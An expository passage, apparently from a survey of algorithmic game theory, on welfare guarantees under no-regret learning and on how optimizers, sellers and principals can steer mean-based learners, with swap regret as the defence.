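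The providers' game is $(1,1)$-smooth. The places that have a provider in $x^*$ but none in $x$ together hold at least $\text{OPT}-W(x)$ households, and a provider that moved alone to one of them would get every household there.

Now let $\overline W$ be the average total payoff over a run and $R$ the sum of all players' regrets per round. Since no player could have gained more than its regret by playing $x_i^*$ throughout,

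$$\overline W\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_t\sum_i u_i(x_i^*,x_{-i}^t)-R\;\ge\;\lambda\,\text{OPT}-\mu\,\overline W-R.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\overline W\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda\,\text{OPT}-R}{1+\mu}.$$

As regret vanishes, the providers therefore connect at least 9,500 households on average, half of the best possible number. If they all choose the city, they connect 10,000, so the bound is nearly exact here. The bound holds for any algorithms with low regret. Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning in Games*, note that some algorithms approach it much faster than one would predict from worst-case regret. If every player uses optimistic gradient descent, for example, the shortfall due to regret shrinks like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

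Researchers have calculated the constants for many games. The price of anarchy is the ratio between the best possible total and the total in the worst equilibrium.

| Game | $\lambda,\ \mu$ | Long-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Market sharing | 1, 1 | At least 1/2 of the best total |
| Simultaneous second-price auctions, without bids above value | 1, 1 | At least 1/2 of the best total |
| Simultaneous first-price auctions | $1-1/e$, 1 | At least 63% of the best total |
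| Road networks with linear delays | 5/3, 1/3 | At most 2.5 times the least total delay |

The auction rows assume that extra goods are worth less to a bidder the more it already has, and they include the seller's revenue in total welfare. The road row concerns costs, so the inequality is reversed and the ratio is $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. The first-price row comes from *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015), which uses a version of smoothness where $\mu$ multiplies revenue and the guaranteed fraction is $\lambda/\max(1,\mu)$. The paper also proves that the guarantee holds when bidders' values are private and change at random from round to round.

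### The cost of one unconstrained player

The bound depends on every player having low regret. A player with regret $r$ per round lowers it by $r/(1+\mu)$, unless other players do better than their best fixed actions and so have negative regret. With ten providers, one of them could in principle forgo nearly 10,000 households a month, which would cut the guarantee from 9,500 to about 4,500. With two providers, the city and one town, the guarantee would fall from 5,500 to 750. One careless or hostile player matters less in a large market than in a game between one learner and one optimizer, which has only two players.

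An optimizer may well have high regret, because steering a learner can require actions that look poor in hindsight. In the variant of rock-paper-scissors with costly ties, the optimizer earns its Stackelberg value of 5/9 per round while the learner plays paper. Always playing scissors against paper would have earned 1 per round, so the optimizer's regret is 4/9 per round. The optimizer accepts this regret because a learner facing constant scissors would stop playing paper.

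In some games, welfare guarantees hold even if only the learners have low regret. Blum and colleagues prove one for valid games, a class that includes market sharing, provided that extra activity never reduces total welfare. If some players have no regret and the others do anything, total welfare is at least half of what the no-regret players could have achieved by themselves. For the internet providers, the proof is the earlier argument with the sum taken over the learners alone. The learners' payoffs cannot add up to more than the number of households connected, and each learner could have moved to a place that nobody served.

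With nine learners and one arbitrary provider, the guarantee is 9,000 households, half of the 18,000 that the nine could reach. With one learner and one arbitrary provider choosing between the city and a town, the guarantee is 5,000, compared with 750 from the general formula. The households take no action, so they are third parties, and the constraint on learning guarantees them an outcome. It does so because a provider earns money only by connecting people. The guarantee protects the households only as a group, so any particular town may get nothing.

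Blum and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the learners themselves. When $k$ souvenir sellers choose where to stand and $n$ tourists buy from the first stand they meet, a seller with no regret makes at least $n/(2k-2)$ sales a day on average, whatever the others do. That is more than half of an equal share. A seller can achieve this by copying a spot chosen at random from all those its rivals have used. The result does not bound how far the tourists walk.

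Blum and colleagues warn that this robustness does not hold in every game. In some games, adding players who may act in any way can make both welfare and the learners' own payoffs arbitrarily bad.

In the standard search advertising auction, the highest bidder gets the most prominent slot, the next bidder gets the next slot, and each advertiser pays the bid below its own for every click. Lucier and Paes Leme (2010), in *Improved Social Welfare Bounds for GSP at Equilibrium*, prove that when all bidders have no regret, the best possible welfare is at most about 3.164 times what the auction achieves. If some bidders are irrational, the total welfare of all bidders is still at least $1/3.164$ of the best total that the rational bidders could have had alone. No auction could guarantee a share of the irrational bidders' potential welfare, because one with a very high value might bid zero.

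This guarantee assumes that irrational bidders never bid more than a click is worth to them. Suppose a learner values the only slot at 1, and a saboteur values it at nothing but always bids 2. The learner can't win at a profit, so it has no regret, and welfare is zero. Lucier and Paes Leme therefore describe their irrational bidders as novices, not adversaries. In *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012), Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues later reduced the factor for no-regret bidders to 2.310 when values are fixed and 2.927 when they are uncertain. They also show that the guarantee weakens gradually as a small fraction of players become irrational.

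Welfare in these auctions is the total value of the clicks to the advertisers, before subtracting what they pay. It therefore includes the advertisers' profits and the search engine's revenue, but not the interests of the people who see the ads. A click on a misleading ad counts for as much as the advertiser would be willing to pay for it.

### Games with weak bounds

Smoothness can fail to give a useful guarantee when players gain only by switching together. Suppose two firms choose between technical standards A and B. Each earns 100 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If both always choose B, neither has regret of either kind, because switching alone would earn nothing. They earn a total of 2 out of a possible 200. The smoothness inequality at this outcome is $0\ge 200\lambda-2\mu$, so $\mu$ must be at least $100\lambda$ and the guaranteed fraction is below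 1%. This fraction approaches zero as the payoff from A grows.

Roughgarden gives a more extreme case, in which players build links in a network and all suffer an infinite penalty if it becomes disconnected. If one player switches to its part in the best network, the current network may become disconnected, so no finite values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ work. At the other extreme, *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2023) discusses games with a very large number of players, each with little influence. Under natural conditions, $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ approaches 1 in these games, and equilibria become almost fully efficient.

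### Whose payoffs count

Even a perfect welfare bound may be bad for a third party. In the Up/Down game, the inequality holds with $\lambda=1/2$ and $\mu=0$, and two players without regret do better than this bound, reaching the highest possible total of 2 per round. They do so by playing Right and Down, which makes the third party lose 10.

A pricing game in *Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2023) shows the same conflict between sellers and customers. Two sellers offer similar products, have no costs, and can each charge 2 or 4. Each cell gives the first seller's profit, then the second's.

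| | Second seller charges 2 | Second seller charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller charges 2** | 7, 7 | 10, 6 |
| **First seller charges 4** | 6, 10 | 12, 12 |

Neither seller has regret if both always charge 2 or if both always charge 4. In the smoothness bound, welfare is the sellers' total profit, which equals customers' spending because there are no costs. It is 14 when customers buy seven units at 2, and 24 when they buy six units at 4. A lower bound on welfare is therefore a lower bound on customers' spending. The "optimal" outcome is the one that a monopolist owning both shops would choose.

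One remedy is to include the third party's payoff in $W$. Roughgarden observes that his proof still works if $W$ is larger than the sum of the players' payoffs, as long as the smoothness inequality holds for that $W$. Auction results can include the seller's revenue in this way. The extension suits third parties who benefit from play. If they are harmed, $W$ may be smaller than the players' total, and the first step of the proof then fails, as it does in the Up/Down game when $W$ includes the loss of 10.

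Including a party in total welfare does not guarantee it a share. If a customer always buys one unit worth 10 to them and the sellers have no costs, the total for the sellers and the customer is 10 at any price up to 10. Welfare is therefore at its maximum even when the price is 10 and the sellers take everything.

A third party may also care about something other than a sum. Suppose 100 equal jobs choose among 100 servers, and a client is waiting for the whole batch. Each round, ten jobs chosen at random land on one randomly chosen server, and the other 90 each have their own. A job takes as long as the number of jobs on its server, so the average is 1.9 units of time. Moving to any other server would raise a job's average to about 1.99, so no job has regret of either kind. But the client waits 10 units every round, when putting each job on its own server would take 1. Blum and colleagues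 prove that with $n$ servers, the wait under no regret can be of order $\sqrt n$ times the best possible, compared with $\log n/\log\log n$ in the worst Nash equilibrium.

### Reaching a better equilibrium

Smoothness guarantees hold even at the worst equilibrium, so a designer might hope to improve welfare by choosing learning rules that lead to a better one. Holding each learner to a tougher standard is not necessarily enough. Crippa and colleagues compare each learner with the best sequence of actions in hindsight that switches a limited number of times. They show that when all players meet this standard, the possible long-run distributions of play, and therefore the worst-case welfare, are the same as under ordinary no regret. Other constraints may help more. Balcan, Blum and Chen found in *Diversified Strategies for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Multiagent Systems* (2018) that requiring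 players to diversify their strategies can lead to equilibria with higher welfare.

Barman and Ligett prove in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) that, in games with many players, finding any coarse correlated equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm or learning process can find one in every such game. The same is true of correlated equilibria, so requiring no swap regret does not remove the difficulty.

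The proof starts from a game in which it is hard to tell whether any outcome gives the players a total payoff that reaches some target. It changes the payoffs so that each player gets an equal share of the total, and it adds a way for each player to opt out. A player who opts out alone gets an equal share of the target, and the others get nothing. If everyone opts out, each gets a small payoff, and this is the worst equilibrium. A better equilibrium exists only if some outcome in the original game reaches the target, so finding one would solve the original problem.

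The result applies to games that have a compact description, such as a road network, but an enormous full table of payoffs. Given the full table, a linear program finds the best equilibrium in time polynomial in the table's size. Barman and Ligett also give a fast method for finding nearly optimal correlated equilibria when each player's payoff depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions. Some models of price competition have this form, and for them the method finds an equilibrium that is good for the sellers.

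Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that one no-regret algorithm, a "clairvoyant" version of gradient descent, improves on the smoothness bound while play still approaches the coarse correlated equilibria. An algorithm can beat the bound without beating the worst equilibrium, because the bound can be lower than that equilibrium's welfare, as it is in the Up/Down game.

*Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) studies how many rounds two players need to reach a nearly optimal coarse correlated equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, average play is a mixture of $T$ outcomes, in each of which the players randomise independently. Finding a good equilibrium of this form is computationally hard when $T$ is much smaller than the number of actions $n$, even if the players know the whole game and can coordinate. Unless P = NP, players with realistic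 computing power therefore need roughly $n$ rounds to get within a small error that shrinks as a power of $1/n$. This barrier matters when each player has an enormous number of strategies, but not when two shops choose among a handful of prices.

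## How a counterpart can steer a no-regret learner

An optimizer can earn about its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by repeating one mixed action so that the learner settles on a best response. It can sometimes earn much more against a mean-based learner by changing its action midway, because such a learner favors the actions that would have done best on average so far.

### Earning the Stackelberg value

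Let $V$ be the Stackelberg value, $y^*$ the optimizer's mixed action that achieves it and $b$ the learner's response. As in the argument about menus, if the optimizer repeats $y^*$ and $b$ is the learner's only best response, the learner comes to play $b$. If $b$ gives the learner at least $\kappa$ more per round than any other action, each departure from $b$ adds at least $\kappa$ to its regret, so a learner with total regret $R$ departs in at most $R/\kappa$ rounds. These rounds become a negligible share of a long run, so the optimizer's average payoff approaches $V$.

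Often $b$ only ties with another action, so the optimizer again has to shift its mix slightly. Deng and colleagues show that a suitable shift exists if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, which means that no mix of the other actions does at least as well against everything the optimizer might play. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, then guarantees a mixed action $y'$ against which $b$ is strictly best by some margin $\kappa$. The optimizer plays $y'$ with a small probability $\delta$ and $y^*$ otherwise. This makes $b$ the best response by at least $\delta\kappa$, so the learner plays other actions in at most $R/(\delta\kappa)$ rounds. The optimizer gives up $\delta\,(V-u_O(b,y'))$ per round, and it can make this amount as small as it likes if the run is long enough.

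In the variant of rock-paper-scissors with costly ties, the optimizer's best commitment is to play rock with probability 2/9 and scissors otherwise, which leaves the learner indifferent between rock and paper. If the optimizer raises the probability of rock to 1/4, paper becomes better for the learner than rock by 0.25 and better than scissors by much more. The learner then plays paper in all but at most $4R$ rounds. The optimizer earns 0.5 in each round the learner plays paper, slightly less than its Stackelberg value of 0.556.

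Deng and colleagues also show that the optimizer cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value $V$ if the learner has no swap regret, if the learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant. In the constant-sum case, earning more than $V$ would leave the learner with less than the minimum that a no-regret learner secures for itself. Manipulation therefore requires a learner with at least three actions and a game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed.

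### Earning more from a mean-based learner

Hartline presents a small game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, in which manipulation pays. Each cell gives the learner's payoff, then the optimizer's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| **Down** | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The optimizer earns a positive payoff only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. It can't earn a positive average payoff by committing to a fixed mix of Up and Down. If it plays Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer −2 a round. If it plays Up between 50% and about 91% of the time, the learner plays Right, but the optimizer plays Up at least as often as Down, so its average payoff is at most 0. If it plays Up more often still, the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

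The game now runs for 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Up for the first 500 and Down for the rest. An idealised mean-based learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Suppose it chooses Left when the two actions tie in round 1 and Right when they tie in round 551.

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Learner earns | Optimizer earns | Final totals for Left, Mid, Right |
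|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50 | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | −50 | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 0 | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

The optimizer earns 900, or 0.9 per round, in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. The learner earns 0, and its best fixed action would also have earned 0, so its external regret is zero. The optimizer has no external regret either, since playing Down in every round against the same responses would also have earned 900. Their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and an inspector who calculated only external regret would find nothing wrong with either player.

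Swap regret does reveal the problem. The learner earned nothing in the 450 rounds when it played Right, and playing Mid in those rounds would have earned it 450 in total, so its swap regret is 450.

This happens because the learner's totals are out of date. When the learner switches to Right in round 551, Mid has been the better action for 50 rounds, but Mid's total still includes a loss of 500 from the first half. Mid gains only one point per round, so it needs another 450 rounds to catch up, and by then the run is over. If the learner kept a separate record for the rounds in which it played Right, that record would start in round 551. As Hartline explains, Mid would take the lead in it almost immediately.

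Real algorithms respond less sharply than the idealised learner, which makes them harder to exploit in short runs. Against a learner using exponential weights with the standard learning rate for the length of the run, the same plan earns the optimizer about 0.26 per round over 1,000 rounds. Left's small lead builds up slowly, so the learner often plays Right during the Up phase. Over 100,000 rounds, the optimizer earns about 0.8 per round, so in this game the manipulation becomes more effective in longer runs even though the no-regret guarantee becomes stronger.

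A third party can be worse off under manipulation than under any commitment. Suppose the third party gains 10 when the learner plays Right and the optimizer plays Up, and loses 10 when the learner plays Right and the optimizer plays Down. If the optimizer commits to repeating one mixed action, the learner settles on Right only if Up is at least as likely as Down, so the third party loses nothing on average. In the 1,000-round plan, the optimizer always plays Down when the learner plays Right, and the third party loses 4,500 in total.

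### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues showed how a seller could use this kind of manipulation on a buyer who bids for one item per round. In their example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.50 in a quarter and 1 in the other quarter. The buyer knows the value before bidding and runs a separate mean-based learner for each of the three values. Against a rational buyer, the seller can do no better than a fixed price, and prices of 0.25, 0.50 and 1 all earn the seller 0.25 per round.

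Suppose instead that the seller accepts only bids of 0 or 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 gets the item free in the first half of the run and at a price of 1 in the second half. The three learners behave as follows:

- When the value is 1, the buyer never loses by bidding 1 and always does so.
- When the value is 0.50, bidding 1 gains 0.50 a round in the first half and loses 0.50 a round in the second. Its total reaches zero only at the end of the run, so the buyer keeps bidding 1.
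- When the value is 0.25, bidding 1 gains 0.25 a round and then loses 0.75 a round. The buyer stops two thirds of the way through the run.

The seller earns a third of a unit per round. It can sell the item in every round and leave the buyer with almost nothing by offering more bids and timing when each is cheap and when it is expensive. Braverman and colleagues prove that one such auction works for every distribution of values, and the seller can set all its prices before the first round.

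| Seller's method | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fixed price of 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Fixed price of 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Free, then 1 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.458 |
| Full extraction | Nearly 0.50 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0.50 |

Full extraction does not reduce total surplus. Compared with a fixed price of 0.25, it only transfers surplus from the buyer to the seller. Compared with the two higher prices, it raises total surplus, because the item now sells even when its value is low. A supplier whom the seller pays for each item would therefore do at least as well under full extraction as under any of the fixed prices, although the buyer gets no surplus.

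This auction works only if the buyer considers bidding more than the item is worth. In the standard auctions for search advertising, such bids never help, so a sensible buyer rules them out. Against a mean-based buyer who rules them out, the seller does best by charging winners their own bids and lowering the minimum bid over time. In the example, a minimum of 0.50 for the first third of the rounds and 0.25 afterwards earns the seller about 0.29 per round. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 0.50 to the end, because that bid built up a lead while it was the only one that could win. Total surplus is again 0.458, less than at a fixed price of 0.25 but more than at the other two fixed prices.

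Braverman and colleagues also designed a no-regret algorithm that limits the seller to the revenue a fixed price would earn. At each value, the buyer avoids regret relative to both fixed bids and its own behaviour at lower values. In the example, a buyer with a value of 0.50 would follow the policy it uses at 0.25 and stop bidding 1 when the price became too high.

Full extraction is harder with several buyers. The seller must give the item to whoever values it most in almost every round, so it can't just give items away at the start. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) designed an auction that achieves full extraction when all the buyers are mean-based and draw their values from the same distribution.

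### Free-fall contracts

A similar plan works on a worker. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study a principal who pays an agent a share of the proceeds each time a project succeeds. The principal sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard the agent worked. Success is worth 1, and the agent has three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
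|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

If the terms never change, the principal can offer a share just above 1/3, which leads to moderate effort, or a share just above 2/3, which leads to high effort. Either way the principal earns about 1/3 per round.

Suppose the agent is a mean-based learner. The principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the run, and the agent works hard. The principal then offers nothing for the second half. High effort now loses the agent 1/2 a round and moderate effort only 1/6, so the total payoff from high effort quickly falls behind. Moderate effort would have earned about 1/6 a round during the first half, so its total stays above zero until the run ends, and the agent keeps making a moderate effort for no pay. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a "free-fall" contract because the agent drops through its levels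 of effort once the pay stops.

| Contract | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff | Total surplus | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of about 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 50% |
| Fixed share of about 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 100% |
| Free-fall | 5/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 75% |

Manipulation can lower or raise total surplus, depending on which fixed contract it replaces. If the principal would otherwise have offered 2/3, the agent loses 1/6 per round, the principal gains 1/12, and total surplus falls by 1/12. If the principal would have offered 1/3, total surplus rises and the agent is no worse off. A client who needs the project to succeed is worse off in the first case, where the success rate falls from 100%, and better off in the second, where it rises from 50%.

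Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when the principal pays the agent a share of the proceeds, no sequence of shares earns the principal more than the best free-fall contract. Any payment made during the fall would be more useful earlier, because it would keep the agent at a more productive level of effort for longer.

In some cases both sides gain. Guruganesh and colleagues construct projects with $n$ levels of effort where every reasonable fixed contract earns the principal about the same, and the best one, by a small margin, induces very little effort. A principal who plans to stop paying later can profitably pay generously at first, which leads to much more productive work. Compared with the best fixed contract, total surplus grows by a factor of order $n$ and the agent's payoff by a factor of order $\log n$. If the agent had no swap regret, the principal could do no better than the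 best fixed contract, and the agent would earn less. A learner's resistance to manipulation can therefore harm both the learner and anyone outside the contract who benefits from the work.

### Steering with payments

A mediator can also steer learners by paying them, and it may do so to serve someone other than the learners. In the pricing game from Crippa and colleagues, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to charge 2 and also for both to charge 4, and customers prefer the lower price.

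Suppose a consumer group promises to pay a seller 3 whenever it charges 2 and its rival charges 4. If the rival charges 4, a seller then earns 10 plus the payment of 3 by charging 2, and 12 by charging 4. If the rival charges 2, the seller earns 7 by charging 2 and 6 by charging 4, without any payment. Each round in which a seller charges 4 therefore adds at least 1 to its regret, so a seller with total regret $R$ charges 4 at most $R$ times. The group pays in at most $2R$ rounds, for a total of at most $6R$. Its average payment per round goes to zero, and customers end up spending 14 per round instead of the 24 they would spend if both sellers charged 4.

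The same method could make customers worse off. A trade association could promise each seller a payment of 2 for charging 4 while its rival charged 2, which would make the high price better for each seller whatever the other did. The association's average cost would also fall toward zero. The sellers' learning rules don't protect customers from this, and the outcome for customers depends on who makes the promise.

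*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of the method. Suppose there are $n$ players with payoffs between 0 and 1, and the mediator wants them to play a particular Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Whenever a player plays its equilibrium action, the mediator pays it a small bonus $\alpha$, plus 1 if any other player deviates. The extra 1 covers anything the player could have gained by responding to those deviations. The equilibrium action is therefore better than any other by at least $\alpha$ in every round.

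A player with total regret $R$ then departs from the target in at most a fraction $R/(\alpha T)$ of rounds. The average payment to each player is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(n-1)R}{\alpha T},$$

where the second term covers rounds in which someone else departs. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt{(n-1)R/T}$ makes both terms equal, and their sum goes to zero as the run gets longer. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, average payments shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, so the run must be 16 times as long to halve them.

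The mediator's total spending must still grow without limit, because Zhang and colleagues show that some no-regret players can outlast any fixed budget $B$. These players stay in a bad equilibrium except when the promised payments would make them want to leave it, and in those rounds they choose actions that cost the mediator more than 1/2. This can happen at most $2B$ times before the money runs out, so their regret stays small. To steer players to an equilibrium in which they randomise, the mediator must recommend actions as well as pay. Recommendations also let it steer players to correlated equilibria.

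A mediator can use vanishing payments to help choose among equilibria, but not to sustain an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. In the Up/Down game, Down always earns the second player 1 more than Up. To protect the third party, a mediator would have to pay that player more than 1 a round to play Up for as long as the game lasted. This would be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise lose 10 a round.

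The mediator need not know the players' payoffs in advance. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) describes a principal who uses a no-regret algorithm to set payments for an agent that is also learning. The two algorithms can reach an equilibrium in which the payments exactly offset the agent's preferences, so the principal can work out those preferences from its average payments. The principal can then steer the agents to the outcome that is best for itself after payments. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the mediator learns and steers during the same run, and its average payments again go to zero.

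### Whether difficulty protects the learner

An optimizer without a budget for payments may also lack information. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that research on steering often assumes that the optimizer knows a lot, including the learner's payoffs. Guruganesh and colleagues argue that a principal could easily learn most of what it needs by sampling, except for the length of the run.

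Even with full information, finding the best plan can take too long. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) considers an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs, the number of rounds $T$ and the learning rate of a learner that uses exponential weights. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within $cT$ of the highest possible total payoff, for some constant $c>0$. The optimizer's average shortfall per round may therefore stay above a fixed amount, however long the run. The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2.

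*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* extends this result to a broad class of mean-based learners, and to optimizers that may randomise in each round. In the games built for the proof, each point in a network has a reward that the optimizer must first prepare, at no immediate profit, and then collect. Preparing the reward at one point spoils the rewards at its neighbours. To plan well, the optimizer therefore has to find a large set of points with no two connected, a well-known computationally hard problem.

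These results offer learners little practical protection. They concern near-optimal plans, but an optimizer needs only a plan that beats its Stackelberg value. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, it can do that by changing its action once. In the hard games, the number of actions also grows with the length of the run, whereas a shop chooses from a short list of prices. Assos and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for auctions, contracts and games with two actions per player. An optimizer that finds nothing better can still calculate its Stackelberg commitment quickly by linear programming.

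Adding noise to the learner's totals makes its next action less predictable, but the noise would have to be very large to prevent steering. In the 1,000-round example, Mid is 500 points behind when the optimizer switches to Down. Follow the Perturbed Leader adds noise but is still mean-based, so the same plan works against it in a long enough run.

*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies noise in zero-sum games, where a no-regret learner already limits the optimizer's long-run average gain to zero. Without noise, an optimizer can still collect a total of order $\sqrt T$ above the value of the game. One way is to play a safe strategy against which several of the learner's actions tie, see how the learner tends to choose among them, and lean slightly towards an action that profits from this choice. The optimizer leans so gradually that the learner's behaviour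 hardly changes. The paper shows that, at the usual learning rate, this method still earns order $\sqrt T$ when the learner's totals contain random errors, provided the learner's average choice leaves room for profit. The gain per round still vanishes, but this is due to the regret guarantee, not the noise.

Uncertainty about when the run will end is a more effective protection. Suppose the optimizer in the earlier example plans for 1,000 rounds. If the run stops after 550, the optimizer has earned nothing. If the run continues past round 1,000 and the optimizer keeps playing Down, the learner switches to Mid and the optimizer loses its 900 within another 450 rounds. The optimizer could keep the 900 by alternating between Up and Down, but its average per round would fall towards zero as the run went on.

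Guruganesh and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for contracts. Suppose the principal knows only that the run will last between $T$ and $\gamma T$ rounds. For any percentage advantage over the best fixed contract, however small, no plan can guarantee that advantage for every length in this range if $\gamma$ is large enough. For any given $\gamma$, some smaller advantage remains possible. The learner does not need to know the length, since some no-regret algorithms work without it.

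## What a no-swap-regret guarantee adds

Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer playing against a no-swap-regret learner can average no more than its Stackelberg value $V$ per round in the long run, even if the learner doesn't know what the optimizer wants. This limits only the optimizer's payoff, so it helps other people only if the optimizer's gains come at their expense.

### Why the cap holds

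As with the no-swap-regret menu, the proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which the learner played $b$, and $\alpha_b$ the optimizer's average mix of actions in those rounds. If $b$ is a best response to $\alpha_b$, the optimizer could have committed to $\alpha_b$ and received $b$ in response, so it averaged at most $V$ in those rounds by the definition of $V$. If $b$ is not a best response, the learner's potential gain from replacing it counts towards swap regret. As swap regret vanishes, either the share of such rounds or the potential gain must become small.

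Small gains need care, because a mistake that costs the learner little may be worth a lot to the optimizer. Deng and colleagues bound the size of the bad groups using the smallest gain among them, but that gain could itself shrink as the run gets longer. Hartline closes this gap. Let $V_b(\rho)$ be the most the optimizer can earn from $b$ using a mix against which $b$ is within $\rho$ of a best response. This is the value of a linear program in which $\rho$ only loosens the constraints, so it is concave and piecewise linear in $\rho$ and cannot jump upwards at zero. Some constant $C$ therefore satisfies $V_b(\rho)\le V+C\rho$ for every action. If $\rho_b$ is the learner's average shortfall in the rounds when it played $b$, the optimizer's average payoff is

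$$\sum_b \beta_b\,u_O(b,\alpha_b)\;\le\;\sum_b\beta_b\,(V+C\rho_b)\;=\;V+Cr,$$

where $r=\sum_b\beta_b\rho_b$ is swap regret per round.

In the game with Left, Mid and Right, $V=0$ and $C=2$. Right is within $\rho$ of a best response only if the optimizer plays Up with probability at least $(1-\rho)/2$, in which case the optimizer earns at most $2\rho$. In the 1,000-round manipulation, the learner's swap regret was 450, or 0.45 per round. The bound is twice that, or 0.9 per round, which is exactly what the optimizer earned. A learner with swap regret of 0.01 per round would have limited the optimizer to at most 0.02 per round.

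No external regret is enough when the learner has two actions or the game is constant-sum. With two actions, the gain from swapping them equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second, so a learner with external regret of at most $R$ has swap regret of at most $2R$. In a constant-sum game, a learner with external regret $R$ falls short of its guaranteed minimum by at most $R$, so the optimizer earns at most $VT+R$.

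### The converse

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that only no-swap-regret algorithms provide this cap in every game. For any algorithm with total swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, the paper constructs a game in which an optimizer earns at least $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value over the run.

The idea is to pay the optimizer for the learner's mistakes. Let $\pi$ be the replacement rule that would have gained the learner $R$. The optimizer has one action for each round of the bad sequence, and that action gives the learner the payoffs from that round. The optimizer's own payoff is

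$$u_O(b,i)=\tfrac12\big[u_L(\pi(b),i)-u_L(b,i)\big].$$

If the optimizer plays these actions in order, the algorithm receives the same payoffs as before and makes the same choices, so the optimizer earns $R/2$. The optimizer earns nothing by committing to a fixed mix, because a learner that best-responds with $b$ cannot gain by switching to $\pi(b)$. Mansour and colleagues then reduce the number of optimizer actions to $2^N$, so the size of the game doesn't depend on the length of the run.

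Few real counterparts have payoffs like these. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a version that fixes the learner's payoffs and varies only the optimizer's. If an algorithm's menu contains a distribution $\varphi$ outside the no-swap-regret menu, a hyperplane separates $\varphi$ from that menu, because the menu is convex. The hyperplane's coefficients define payoffs for an optimizer who prefers $\varphi$ to every outcome in which the learner best-responds.

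Consider a third party whose payoffs are those coefficients with their signs reversed. For that party, $\varphi$ is worse than anything a no-swap-regret learner allows. Every manipulable algorithm therefore gives some conceivable third party a weaker guarantee than a no-swap-regret algorithm would. The argument does not show that anyone with those payoffs exists.

### How long the cap takes to bind

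The constant $C$ can be very large. Hartline illustrates this with a game in which the learner has little reason to avoid the action the optimizer wants. Each cell gives the learner's payoff, then the optimizer's, with 0.01 in place of Hartline's small number $\epsilon$.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 0.01, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever the optimizer might play Up. But if the optimizer always plays Up and the learner plays Left in a share $r/\epsilon$ of the rounds, the learner's swap regret is only $r$ per round, while the optimizer earns $r/\epsilon$ per round, which is 100 times the learner's regret in this table.

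Exponential weights has no swap regret in this game because the learner has only two actions. Suppose it uses the standard learning rate for payoffs of up to 1. Over 10,000 rounds of Up, it plays Left about 40% of the time, so the optimizer earns 0.40 per round. The learner's regret is 0.004 per round, which most inspectors would consider excellent. Over a million rounds, the optimizer still earns about 0.08 per round.

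If the learner knew that its payoffs never exceeded 0.01, it could rescale the algorithm, and the optimizer would earn less than 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds. Rescaling is harder when some choices matter much more to the learner than others. A firm whose algorithm must handle losses of a dollar may be slow to correct an error that costs it a cent, even if the error costs someone else far more. This delay also affects a third party's guarantee, which a finite run can miss by a large constant times $r$.

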